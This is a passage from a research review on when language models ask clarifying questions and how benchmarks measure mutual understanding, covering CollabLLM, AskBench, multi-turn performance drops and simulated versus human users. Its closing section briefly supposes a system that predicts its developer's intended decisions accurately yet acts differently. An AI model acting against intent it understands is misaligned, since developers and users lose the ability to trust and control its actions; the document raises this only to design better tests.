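The models that choose whether to ask are the best test of timing. Training on the new labels made them ask more often. Llama 2 went from asking for clarification on 12% of the questions to 56%, Llama 3 from 40% to 57%, and Gemma from 43% to 61%. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the models chose well by comparing their choices with asking at random equally often.

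Llama 2's decisions about whether to ask matched human labels of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, against 52.1% for random choices. On a second measure, which counts a direct answer as the right choice only if the question was clear and the model's answer would have been correct, it scored 61.9% against 55.4%. Llama 3 and Gemma also beat random choices by a few points on both measures. The method makes the models slightly better at deciding when to ask, but it mainly leads them to ask more questions, and more useful ones.

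A separate classifier, trained only to predict the human ambiguity labels, matched them 59.0% of the time for Llama 2, but its choices led to slightly worse answers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their own method avoids asking when the model couldn't use the reply, even if a person would call the request ambiguous.

### CollabLLM: rewarding the rest of the conversation

Many requests need more than one exchange. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, reward a reply according to how the conversation goes over the following turns. For each candidate reply, a simulated user and the model continue the conversation, and the reward for the result is roughly

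reward = task success − length penalty + engagement

Task success is, for example, whether the final code works. The length penalty covers text the user must read or write, so it includes part of the user's effort, which RegretBench leaves out. A language model rates engagement. The reply's reward is the average over several possible continuations.

In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. An untrained Llama 3.1 8B immediately wrote code that also removed punctuation and common words, which the user hadn't requested. The trained model first asked about the user's preferences. A judge rating only the helpfulness of the immediate reply preferred the untrained model's code. When the reward covered the next two or three turns, the question scored far higher because it led to working code.

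In simulated conversations, one version of the trained model solved 13.0% of coding problems, up from 9.3%, and 16.5% of mathematics problems, up from 11.0%. The untrained model solved 11.0% and 12.5% when told to ask questions. Engagement scores rose much more, but that is less impressive because engagement was part of the reward.

Wu and colleagues used Abg-CoQA, a collection of questions about short passages that the model had not trained on, to test whether it asked at the right times. The trained model asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16.3%, and answered 72.3% of the clear ones directly, down from 90.4%. As with IN3, the two rates would add up to 100% if the model asked at random. Their sum rose from 107% to 125%, so training made the model better at telling the two kinds of question apart as well as more willing to ask.

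That improvement might be hard for a user to notice. Suppose one request in ten is ambiguous. Out of 100 requests, the untrained model would ask about roughly two of the ten ambiguous ones and nine of the 90 clear ones, while the trained model would ask about five and 25. About five in six questions would be unnecessary in both cases, and the trained model would ask nearly three times as many.

Unlike Zhang and colleagues and the AskBench researchers, Wu and colleagues also tested their method with people. They had 201 online workers each write a document with one of three assistants: the untrained model, the same model told to ask questions, or the trained one. The trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4% compared with the untrained model. Workers using the model that had only been told to ask questions took the longest, and one complained that it "asked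 me the same questions over and over".

This is good evidence that well-chosen questions can save people time, at least when they start with only a rough idea of what they want to write. It is weaker evidence about quick requests, because participants had to continue for at least eight turns and couldn't leave as soon as they got a good answer. The trained assistant also made suggestions and guided users through the work, and the study doesn't separate the effect of its questions from the effects of this other help.

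### AskBench: rewarding questions about missing details

AskBench, from *When and What to Ask*, provides more specific feedback about each question. Zhao and colleagues take an ordinary test question with a known answer and have a language model remove or blur important details and list them. A medical question about a 65-year-old man with diabetes and sudden chest pain might become one about "a patient" with chest pain, with a list that includes his age, his medical history and how suddenly the pain began. In a second set, the questions are complete, but the user confidently states something false that the model being tested has to correct.

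A judge model plays the user and reveals a detail from a list only if the tested model asks for it. The training rewards come from the same list.

| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Answers when it should still be asking | −2.0 |
| Asks about none of the listed details | −0.8 |
| Asks about some of them | 0.8 |
| Asks about all of them at once | 1.0 |
| Gives a correct answer on the last turn | 1.0 |
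| Gives a wrong answer on the last turn | −1.0 |
| Is still asking on the last turn | −2.0 |

Zhao and colleagues trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-7B on each kind of question. Training on questions with missing details raised accuracy on them from 33.2% to 61.5%. The trained model gave 67.9% of its answers after obtaining every missing detail, up from 21.4%. It asked an unnecessary question when it already had every detail in 3.0% of conversations, up from 0.3%. The model therefore learned to ask for the missing details, and it usually stopped asking once it had them.

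Better asking may not explain the whole gain in accuracy. The trained model's score on MedQA, a medical test with complete questions, also rose from 65.3% to 93.6%. The model trained on false claims scored 99.2%, which is surprisingly high for such a small model and above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 94.3%. Overlap between the training and test questions, or a lenient judge, could have raised these scores and the AskBench scores as well. Gemini correctly answered 56.7% of the questions with missing details, although it obtained all the details before only 12.4% of its answers. A strong model could evidently guess many of the answers despite the gaps.

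A more basic problem with the training method is that every training request has a missing detail or a false claim, so it never rewards the model for answering a clear request straight away. Zhao and colleagues checked the effect on IN3's vague and clear tasks, and the next table shows their results alongside those for CollabLLM. The sums are comparable only within the same test, because unclear requests are easier to spot in some tests than in others.

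| Model and test | Asks about unclear requests | Answers clear ones directly | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B on Abg-CoQA | 16.3% | 90.4% | 107% |
| After CollabLLM training | 52.8% | 72.3% | 125% |
| Qwen2.5-7B on IN3 | 64.7% | 100% | 165% |
| After AskBench training on missing details | 94.1% | 62.5% | 157% |
| After AskBench training on false claims | 100% | 50.0% | 150% |

On IN3, both AskBench models asked more but scored slightly worse at telling vague tasks from clear ones. The published percentages fit a sample of only 17 vague tasks and eight clear ones. If so, the fall from 100% to 62.5% comes from three of the clear tasks, so it is far from certain that the models got worse, though there is no sign that they improved either.

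Zhao and colleagues describe the result as a cautious habit of asking before answering, which developers could adjust to suit how much interruption users will accept. This would change how often the model asks, but wouldn't necessarily help it recognise a clear request. A better test would add complete requests to the training set and reward the model for answering them at once.

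## Do clarification benchmarks measure mutual understanding?

A benchmark such as RegretBench checks whether the model identifies the hidden intent, while the grounding criterion is about whether the user and the system both believe that the system has understood. The model can identify the intent without either side believing this, and both sides can believe it even though the model has identified the wrong film.

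*Grounding 'Grounding' in NLP* (2021) distinguishes static grounding, which takes the correct interpretation as given, from dynamic grounding, in which the participants build common ground through interaction and clarification. Clarification benchmarks mix the two, because the conversation is dynamic but the grader compares its result with an interpretation that the designer fixed in advance.

### Four conversations about *Annie*

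Suppose a user types "Who played Annie?" and means the 1999 film, so the right name is Alicia Morton.

In an exchange that ends with a confirmed answer, the system asks which film the user means, and the user says, "The 1999 one." The system replies, "In the 1999 film, Alicia Morton," and the user says, "Thanks, that's the one."

The system makes a lucky guess about which film the user means and immediately replies "Alicia Morton". The user has the right name, but neither side knows which film the other has in mind.

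A system sometimes asks a clarifying question and then ignores the reply. For example, it asks which film the user means and the user says "The 1999 one", but the system answers, "In the 1982 film, Aileen Quinn." The user can see that something has gone wrong. Many models in FinInteract also failed to use the replies they got.

In a hidden mismatch, the system asks, "Do you mean the newer film?" The user has heard of only the 1982 and 1999 films, so they say yes, meaning the 1999 one. The system takes this to mean the 2014 film and replies "Quvenzhané Wallis". The user doesn't know the name, so they have no reason to object, and they thank the system and leave.

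| Conversation | Did the model ask? | Was the name right? | Was the user satisfied? | Which film did each have in mind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed answer | Yes | Yes | Yes | The same one, and both know it |
| Lucky guess | No | Yes | Yes | The same one, but neither knows it |
| Ignored reply | Yes | No | No | Different ones, and the user knows it |
| Hidden mismatch | Yes | No | Yes | Different ones, and neither knows it |

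A score that only checks whether the model asked, like the main one in ClarifyMT-Bench, gives the hidden mismatch as much credit as the confirmed answer. A check of the final answer, as in InteractComp, doesn't distinguish the lucky guess from the confirmed answer, or the ignored reply from the hidden mismatch. The three yes-or-no columns together distinguish all four conversations, so a benchmark's users could learn a good deal if it just reported all three.

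Even this combination fails if the conversations change slightly. Suppose the system says "In the 1999 film, Alicia Morton" without asking, and the user confirms the film. The pair now have common ground, but the three columns are the same as for a lucky guess. Or suppose the user in the hidden mismatch had wanted to know whether the film was a musical. The system's "yes" would be correct for both films, so the three columns would be the same as for a confirmed answer. The mistake might not be discovered until the user ordered the disc.

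### What a count of questions leaves out

In *A recipe for annotating grounded clarifications*, Benotti and Blackburn (2021) describe collaborative grounding as "seeking and providing incremental evidence of mutual understanding". A clarifying question such as "Which film?" seeks this evidence but provides little of it. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) likewise treats grounding as something both partners do, by showing what they have understood as well as checking.

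A system can provide evidence of understanding by restating the task ("You want the cast of the 1999 film"), showing the first few rows of a table before completing it, or acknowledging a detail ("Right, the television film"). It can also repair a misunderstanding discovered later. In interviews for *The Collaboration Gap in Human-AI Work* (2026), practitioners described asking AI systems to restate their assumptions, summarise the state of the task and indicate uncertainty. Their teams also created ways to revise or roll back work.

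A count of clarifying questions doesn't capture any of this, and RegretBench penalises models for the words they use, so a restatement counts against them. In RegretBench and InteractComp, the conversation also ends when the model gives its answer, so the user can't say "No, I meant the television one" to correct a misunderstanding.

### When a single reply is enough

Grounding theory also offers a defence of one-shot tests. Clark and Schaefer count a relevant next turn as evidence of understanding, so a correct answer can serve as an acknowledgement. If the user can object but doesn't, one reply may complete the grounding. Requiring a question or a restatement before the answer would often violate the principle of least collaborative effort.

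This defence works best when users can judge the result by looking at it. Someone who asks for a chart of sales by month will see at once if the system has drawn one by region. It works less well for "Who played Annie?", because a user who could recognise the wrong name would seldom need to ask. "Alicia Morton" shows that the system treated the question as one about casting, but not which film the answer refers to. Adding "in the 1999 film" makes that clear, yet a one-shot grader gives both replies the same mark.

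The defence also depends on the user being able to object, which a one-shot benchmark doesn't allow. It can grade the evidence a reply offers, but it can't show whether a user would have accepted that evidence.

### Learning from other people's conversations

Brielen Madureira and David Schlangen argue in *It Couldn’t Help But Overhear* that a model trained on recorded dialogues is an overhearer, because it learns to continue conversations between people who chose their words for each other. A transcript records that a listener asked "Which film?", but not how unsure she was or what else she considered asking. Like the overhearers in Schober and Clark's tangram experiment, the model can't interrupt to find out. Madureira and Schlangen see the same problem in research where annotators label old conversations or judge systems by reading transcripts.

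A small pilot used CoDraw, a game in which one player describes a clip-art scene and another tries to reconstruct it. It covered 90 moments from these games, and the original player had asked for clarification at half of them. Three annotators saw the conversation and the unfinished scene, then decided whether they would ask. One asked at 36% of the moments and another at 85%. Agreement among the three, measured by Cohen's kappa, averaged 0.18 and fell to 0.06 when the original player was included as a fourth annotator.

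The annotators also averaged an F1 score of 0.51 against the original players' choices, which Madureira and Schlangen describe as not much above the best models' 0.41. The two scores aren't really comparable. Because half the moments in the pilot contained a question, an annotator who always asked would have scored 0.67. In the full collection, only about 11% of the second player's utterances are clarification requests, which makes a high F1 score much harder to reach.

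The low agreement is more informative because it suggests there is often no single right moment to ask. It doesn't show that overhearing causes the disagreement. The game's players might have disagreed just as much, but nobody can put several people into the same conversation at the same point to test this. Madureira and Schlangen acknowledge this difficulty and call their results preliminary.

They suggest separating questions anyone could ask about an utterance from those a particular listener needs to ask. ClarifyMT-Bench and RIFTS attach one label to each turn or message, as if every listener had the same needs.

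Madureira and Schlangen warn, citing Benotti and Blackburn's *Grounding as a collaborative process* (2021), that conversations can break down without grounding, though they don't insist that machines should ask clarifying questions exactly when people do. They propose letting models learn by taking part in conversations, for instance through trial and error with rewards. CollabLLM does something close to this. But such training needs a realistic partner, and Madureira and Schlangen admit that relying on a simulated one is somewhat circular.

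### When a task arrives in pieces

A system in a conversation also has to combine information from several turns. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested this by splitting 600 complete instructions into pieces. In one problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he needs to get 60. The simulated user opens with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" and then reveals at most one further detail per turn. A model that has been given only his hourly rate and the target might answer three hours. When the user adds the melting rate, which comes to eight snowballs an hour, the model should change its answer to five.

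Across 15 models and six kinds of task, average performance was 39% lower when models received the instruction in pieces over several messages than when they received it whole. The rewording explains little of this drop, because the models kept about 95% of their original performance when they received all the pieces as a list in one message.

Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times. Performance in the best runs fell by 16% on average, while the gap between the best and worst runs more than doubled. The models often filled in missing details with assumptions, answered too early, and kept relying on those answers after the user supplied more information. In grounding terms, they treated their guesses as common ground, although the user had never accepted them.

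Repeating the details helped. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o averaged 59.1% when it received the pieces one by one, 65.3% when the user repeated all the earlier pieces at each turn, and 76.6% when the user restated everything in a final message. It scored 93.0% with the original instruction. This is some evidence that restating a task helps, though the user restated it here, and a system's own summary might work less well.

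The models in this study are now old. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) ran a similar test on ten models, including the much newer GPT-5.6 Luna, using questions that require several facts. Without documents to search, the models' average score fell by 17% when the question arrived in pieces. With a search system, it fell by 11.7% if each search used everything the user had said, and by 16.3% if each search used only the latest message. The tasks differ too much from Laban and colleagues' to show whether newer models have improved.

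These tests still grade a final answer, but they come closer to measuring understanding than a final answer alone does. If a model solves the snowball problem in one message but fails when the same facts arrive over five turns, poor arithmetic alone doesn't explain the failure. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes the drop in performance to a gap between what users mean and how models interpret them, rather than to a lack of ability. Adding a second component that rewrites the user's messages as explicit instructions reduced the drop.

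Laban and colleagues say that their conversations are not representative of real ones, since few people would reveal a task in such small pieces. But in a smaller experiment with two models, splitting an instruction into just two pieces made results much less reliable.

### How simulated users differ from people

Laban and colleagues' simulated user is given the whole instruction, so it always has details that a person might forget, such as the year of a film. It also doesn't need the answer for anything, whereas a person might need it to engrave a trophy. Simulated users in other tests may also reveal too much. This may have happened in Zhang and colleagues' test, where GPT-4 played the user after being given the expected answers.

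*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) noted that few studies had directly compared simulated users with people. Two studies from 2026 make this comparison using τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. The user asks for something such as a refund or a flight change, and a program checks whether the agent has left the company's database in the right state.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 simulated users talk to the same agent across 165 tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. Simulated users tended to give more details at once. Very short messages made up 29% of people's turns but only 1% when GPT-4o played the user. In one example from the paper, a simulated customer gives a full name, email address, order number and date, while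 a real one says, "Hi, I need help with a return under Sarah." An agent that gets every detail unprompted has little need to ask clarifying questions.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 shopping tasks. Simulated users asked questions in 18.8% of their turns, compared with 9.8% for people. The researchers examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users, and attributed 62.2% of the failures with people to the user alone, compared with 40.0% of those with simulated users. The failures with people reflected ambiguity, misunderstandings and partly followed instructions, which are the problems that grounding is supposed to catch.

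Results also depend on which model plays the user. In a separate test on all 115 of τ-bench's shopping tasks, Seshadri and colleagues changed only that model, and the agent's success rate varied from 67.0% to 75.9%. Success rates with simulated users also differed from those with real people, by an average of 11.7 percentage points for White speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English.

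Their finding that simulated users make the hardest tasks look too hard needs more caution. People succeeded on 30.8% of attempts at tasks where simulated users never had, but the researchers had picked those tasks because all five simulated attempts failed. Some of the tasks probably failed all five times by bad luck, so new attempts would likely go better whoever played the user.

Participants in both studies were acting out written instructions, so they, like the simulated users, had been given an intent. People with their own money at stake might differ from simulated users even more.

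Zhou and colleagues also asked their participants whether the agent had succeeded. Participants considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the program had marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it had marked as passes. The program may have been wrong in some of these cases, since τ-bench has known faults and a customer may accept more than one solution. In others, the customer may have left satisfied with the wrong result, as in the hidden mismatch about *Annie*. Distinguishing these two kinds of case would require asking both sides what they thought they had agreed on.

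### Asking both partners

In *MindCraft* (Bara, CH-Wang and Chai, 2021), pairs of people worked together in the video game Minecraft to make a particular material. Each player had only part of the recipe, and in many games each also lacked some of the tools, so they had to plan together by text chat. Every 75 seconds, the game paused and both players answered three questions about the game and each other. The questions were paired so that, for example, one player said what she was making while the other said what he thought she was making.

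Bara and colleagues counted matching answers as common ground. Across 100 games, the share of matching answers about a player's current task rose from about 12% at the start to over 60% by the end. Players had usually exchanged fewer messages before a mismatch on this question than before a match. Their answers about whether one of them had already made a certain material matched about 80% of the time, but guesses would often have matched too because the question was yes-or-no.

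A match shows at most that the listener knows what the speaker is making, and a lucky guess gets full credit. The grounding criterion also requires the speaker to know that the listener knows, which a match doesn't show.

Later projects have extended the idea. *Towards Collaborative Plan Acquisition through Theory of Mind Modeling in Situated Dialogue* (2023) adds labels for the purpose of each message and studies how partners work out the complete plan. For *Distributed Partial Information Puzzles* (2026), annotators recorded whether each speaker accepted, doubted or rejected a claim about where a block should go, and a program calculated the group's common ground from these records.

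Li, Gatt and Poesio (2025), in *Grounded Misunderstandings in Asymmetric Dialogue*, reanalysed MapTask, a set of conversations in which one person describes a route to another whose map is slightly different. They recorded separately which landmark the speaker meant and which one the listener had in mind. In one example, the speaker's map has two parked vans and the listener's has only one. The listener acknowledges "go to the parked van" while thinking of the wrong van, and the speaker has to correct him. Complete misunderstandings were rare across about 13,000 references to landmarks, but landmarks that appeared twice on one map regularly caused confusion. GPT-5 labelled the transcripts, so the labels reflect an overhearer's interpretation, whereas Bara and colleagues asked the players themselves.

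Hidden mismatches seem to be common at work. *Illusion of Alignment* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a manager who tells an engineer to learn "Torch" before debugging some code. The engineer agrees and studies PyTorch, the modern version of the software, but the manager meant an old version. To find such cases, Liu and colleagues have a model read a meeting transcript and write multiple-choice questions, which each participant answers alone. If the answers differ, the participants disagree about something, whether or not they knew it. In 18 real meetings, this method found an average of 2.89 disagreements per meeting that the participants confirmed they hadn't voiced.

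That figure includes only the disagreements the questions happened to reveal. In artificial dialogues with disagreements planted in advance, the best existing model, GPT-5.4, found 57.7% of them. Liu and colleagues attribute the difficulty to private assumptions that never appear in the transcript.

### A score for mutual understanding

A clarification benchmark could use the same method with a person and a chatbot. After the conversation, it would ask each of them separately what the user had meant on every point that mattered, and whether the system had understood. A simple score would be

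M = (1/N) × Σ mᵢuᵢsᵢ

N is the number of points, such as the film, the disc format and the delivery address. For each point, m is 1 if the user and the system give the same answer, u is 1 if the user thinks the system understood, and s is 1 if the system indicates that it did. Each is 0 otherwise, so a point counts only when all three are 1. The benchmark should also report the share of hidden mismatches, where m is 0 but u and s are both 1.

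Suppose, with invented figures, that two assistants each identify the right film in 80 of 100 conversations.

| Result | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Right film, both sides confident | 75 | 45 |
| Right film, at least one side unsure | 5 | 35 |
| Wrong film, at least one side unsure | 15 | 5 |
| Wrong film, both sides confident | 5 | 15 |

Assistants A and B would get the same score on their final answers, but M is 0.75 for A and 0.45 for B, and B makes three times as many mistakes that nobody is likely to correct.

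The benchmark would have to ask its questions after the conversation, because asking "Which film did you mean?" halfway through would prompt the clarification that the assistant should have sought itself. An assistant could raise M by confirming every trivial detail, so the benchmark would also need to report the user's time and effort. If an assistant always claimed to have understood, its hidden mismatches would go up along with M.

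*The Collaboration Gap* (2025) gives some reason to expect a score like this to be useful. It rated pairs of language models on criteria that included whether they had agreed on the start and goal of a joint task, and pairs with higher ratings got better results. This is only a correlation, and more capable models might both earn higher ratings and get better results.

### Can a model believe that it has understood?

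Many people would deny that a language model believes anything. If they are right, a model could never meet its half of the grounding criterion. The problem is worse if meaning is a relation between expressions and what a speaker intends to communicate, as Bender and Koller (2020, cited by Coelho Mollo and Millière) define it. Someone who accepts that definition and thinks models have no intentions could say that a model doesn't even ask a question when it produces the words "Which film?" A benchmark would then have no mutual understanding to measure.

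One reply is that researchers can't observe people's beliefs directly either. Bara et al. and Liu et al. infer them from what people say when questioned separately, and a benchmark can collect similar evidence about a model. After the user has said "The 1999 one", a tester can ask the model to name the film in a copy of the conversation. The tester can also check whether the model finds the right cast list, orders the right disc and notices when the user mentions a scene that appears only in the 2014 film. If the tester changes the user's reply to "The 2014 one", all of these responses should change too.

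A model's answer to a tester's direct question is weaker evidence than its actions, because the question may lead the model to form an interpretation that didn't affect its earlier actions. So s should depend mainly on whether the model acts consistently on one reading and checks when it has reason to doubt that reading.

The reply also turns M into a test of whether the user and the system would act on the same reading, and whether the user is right to rely on that. This is less than the shared belief that Clark and his colleagues had in mind, but it covers most of what someone ordering a disc needs. The user's half of the criterion doesn't raise the same difficulty, because a person can believe, rightly or wrongly, that a system has understood them.

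### Checking a developer's specification

The same kind of test could help developers who write instructions for AI systems. Suppose a developer tells an agent to "archive inactive accounts", meaning accounts that nobody has logged into for a year. The agent might take "inactive" to mean accounts with no purchases for a year. If it replies "Understood, I'll archive the inactive accounts", it has only repeated the ambiguous word.

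A tester could look for cases where the two readings lead to different actions, such as a customer who logs in every day but never buys anything. The developer and the system would each decide separately what should happen to that account and predict what the other would decide. If they disagree and neither predicted it, the tester has found a hidden mismatch before the agent archives anything.

Agreement on many such cases would be good evidence that the system interprets the specification as the developer does in situations like those tested, but it would reveal little about situations nobody thought to include. It also wouldn't show that the system will follow the specification, because a system could predict the developer's decisions accurately and still act differently. The tester would need to check what the system does with real or realistic accounts, as well as what it says it would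 do.

A specification often has several authors, and Liu and colleagues' meetings suggest that these authors may disagree without knowing it. If two developers give different answers about the customer who never buys anything, the system has no single intent to match, so the developers need to settle the question between themselves first.
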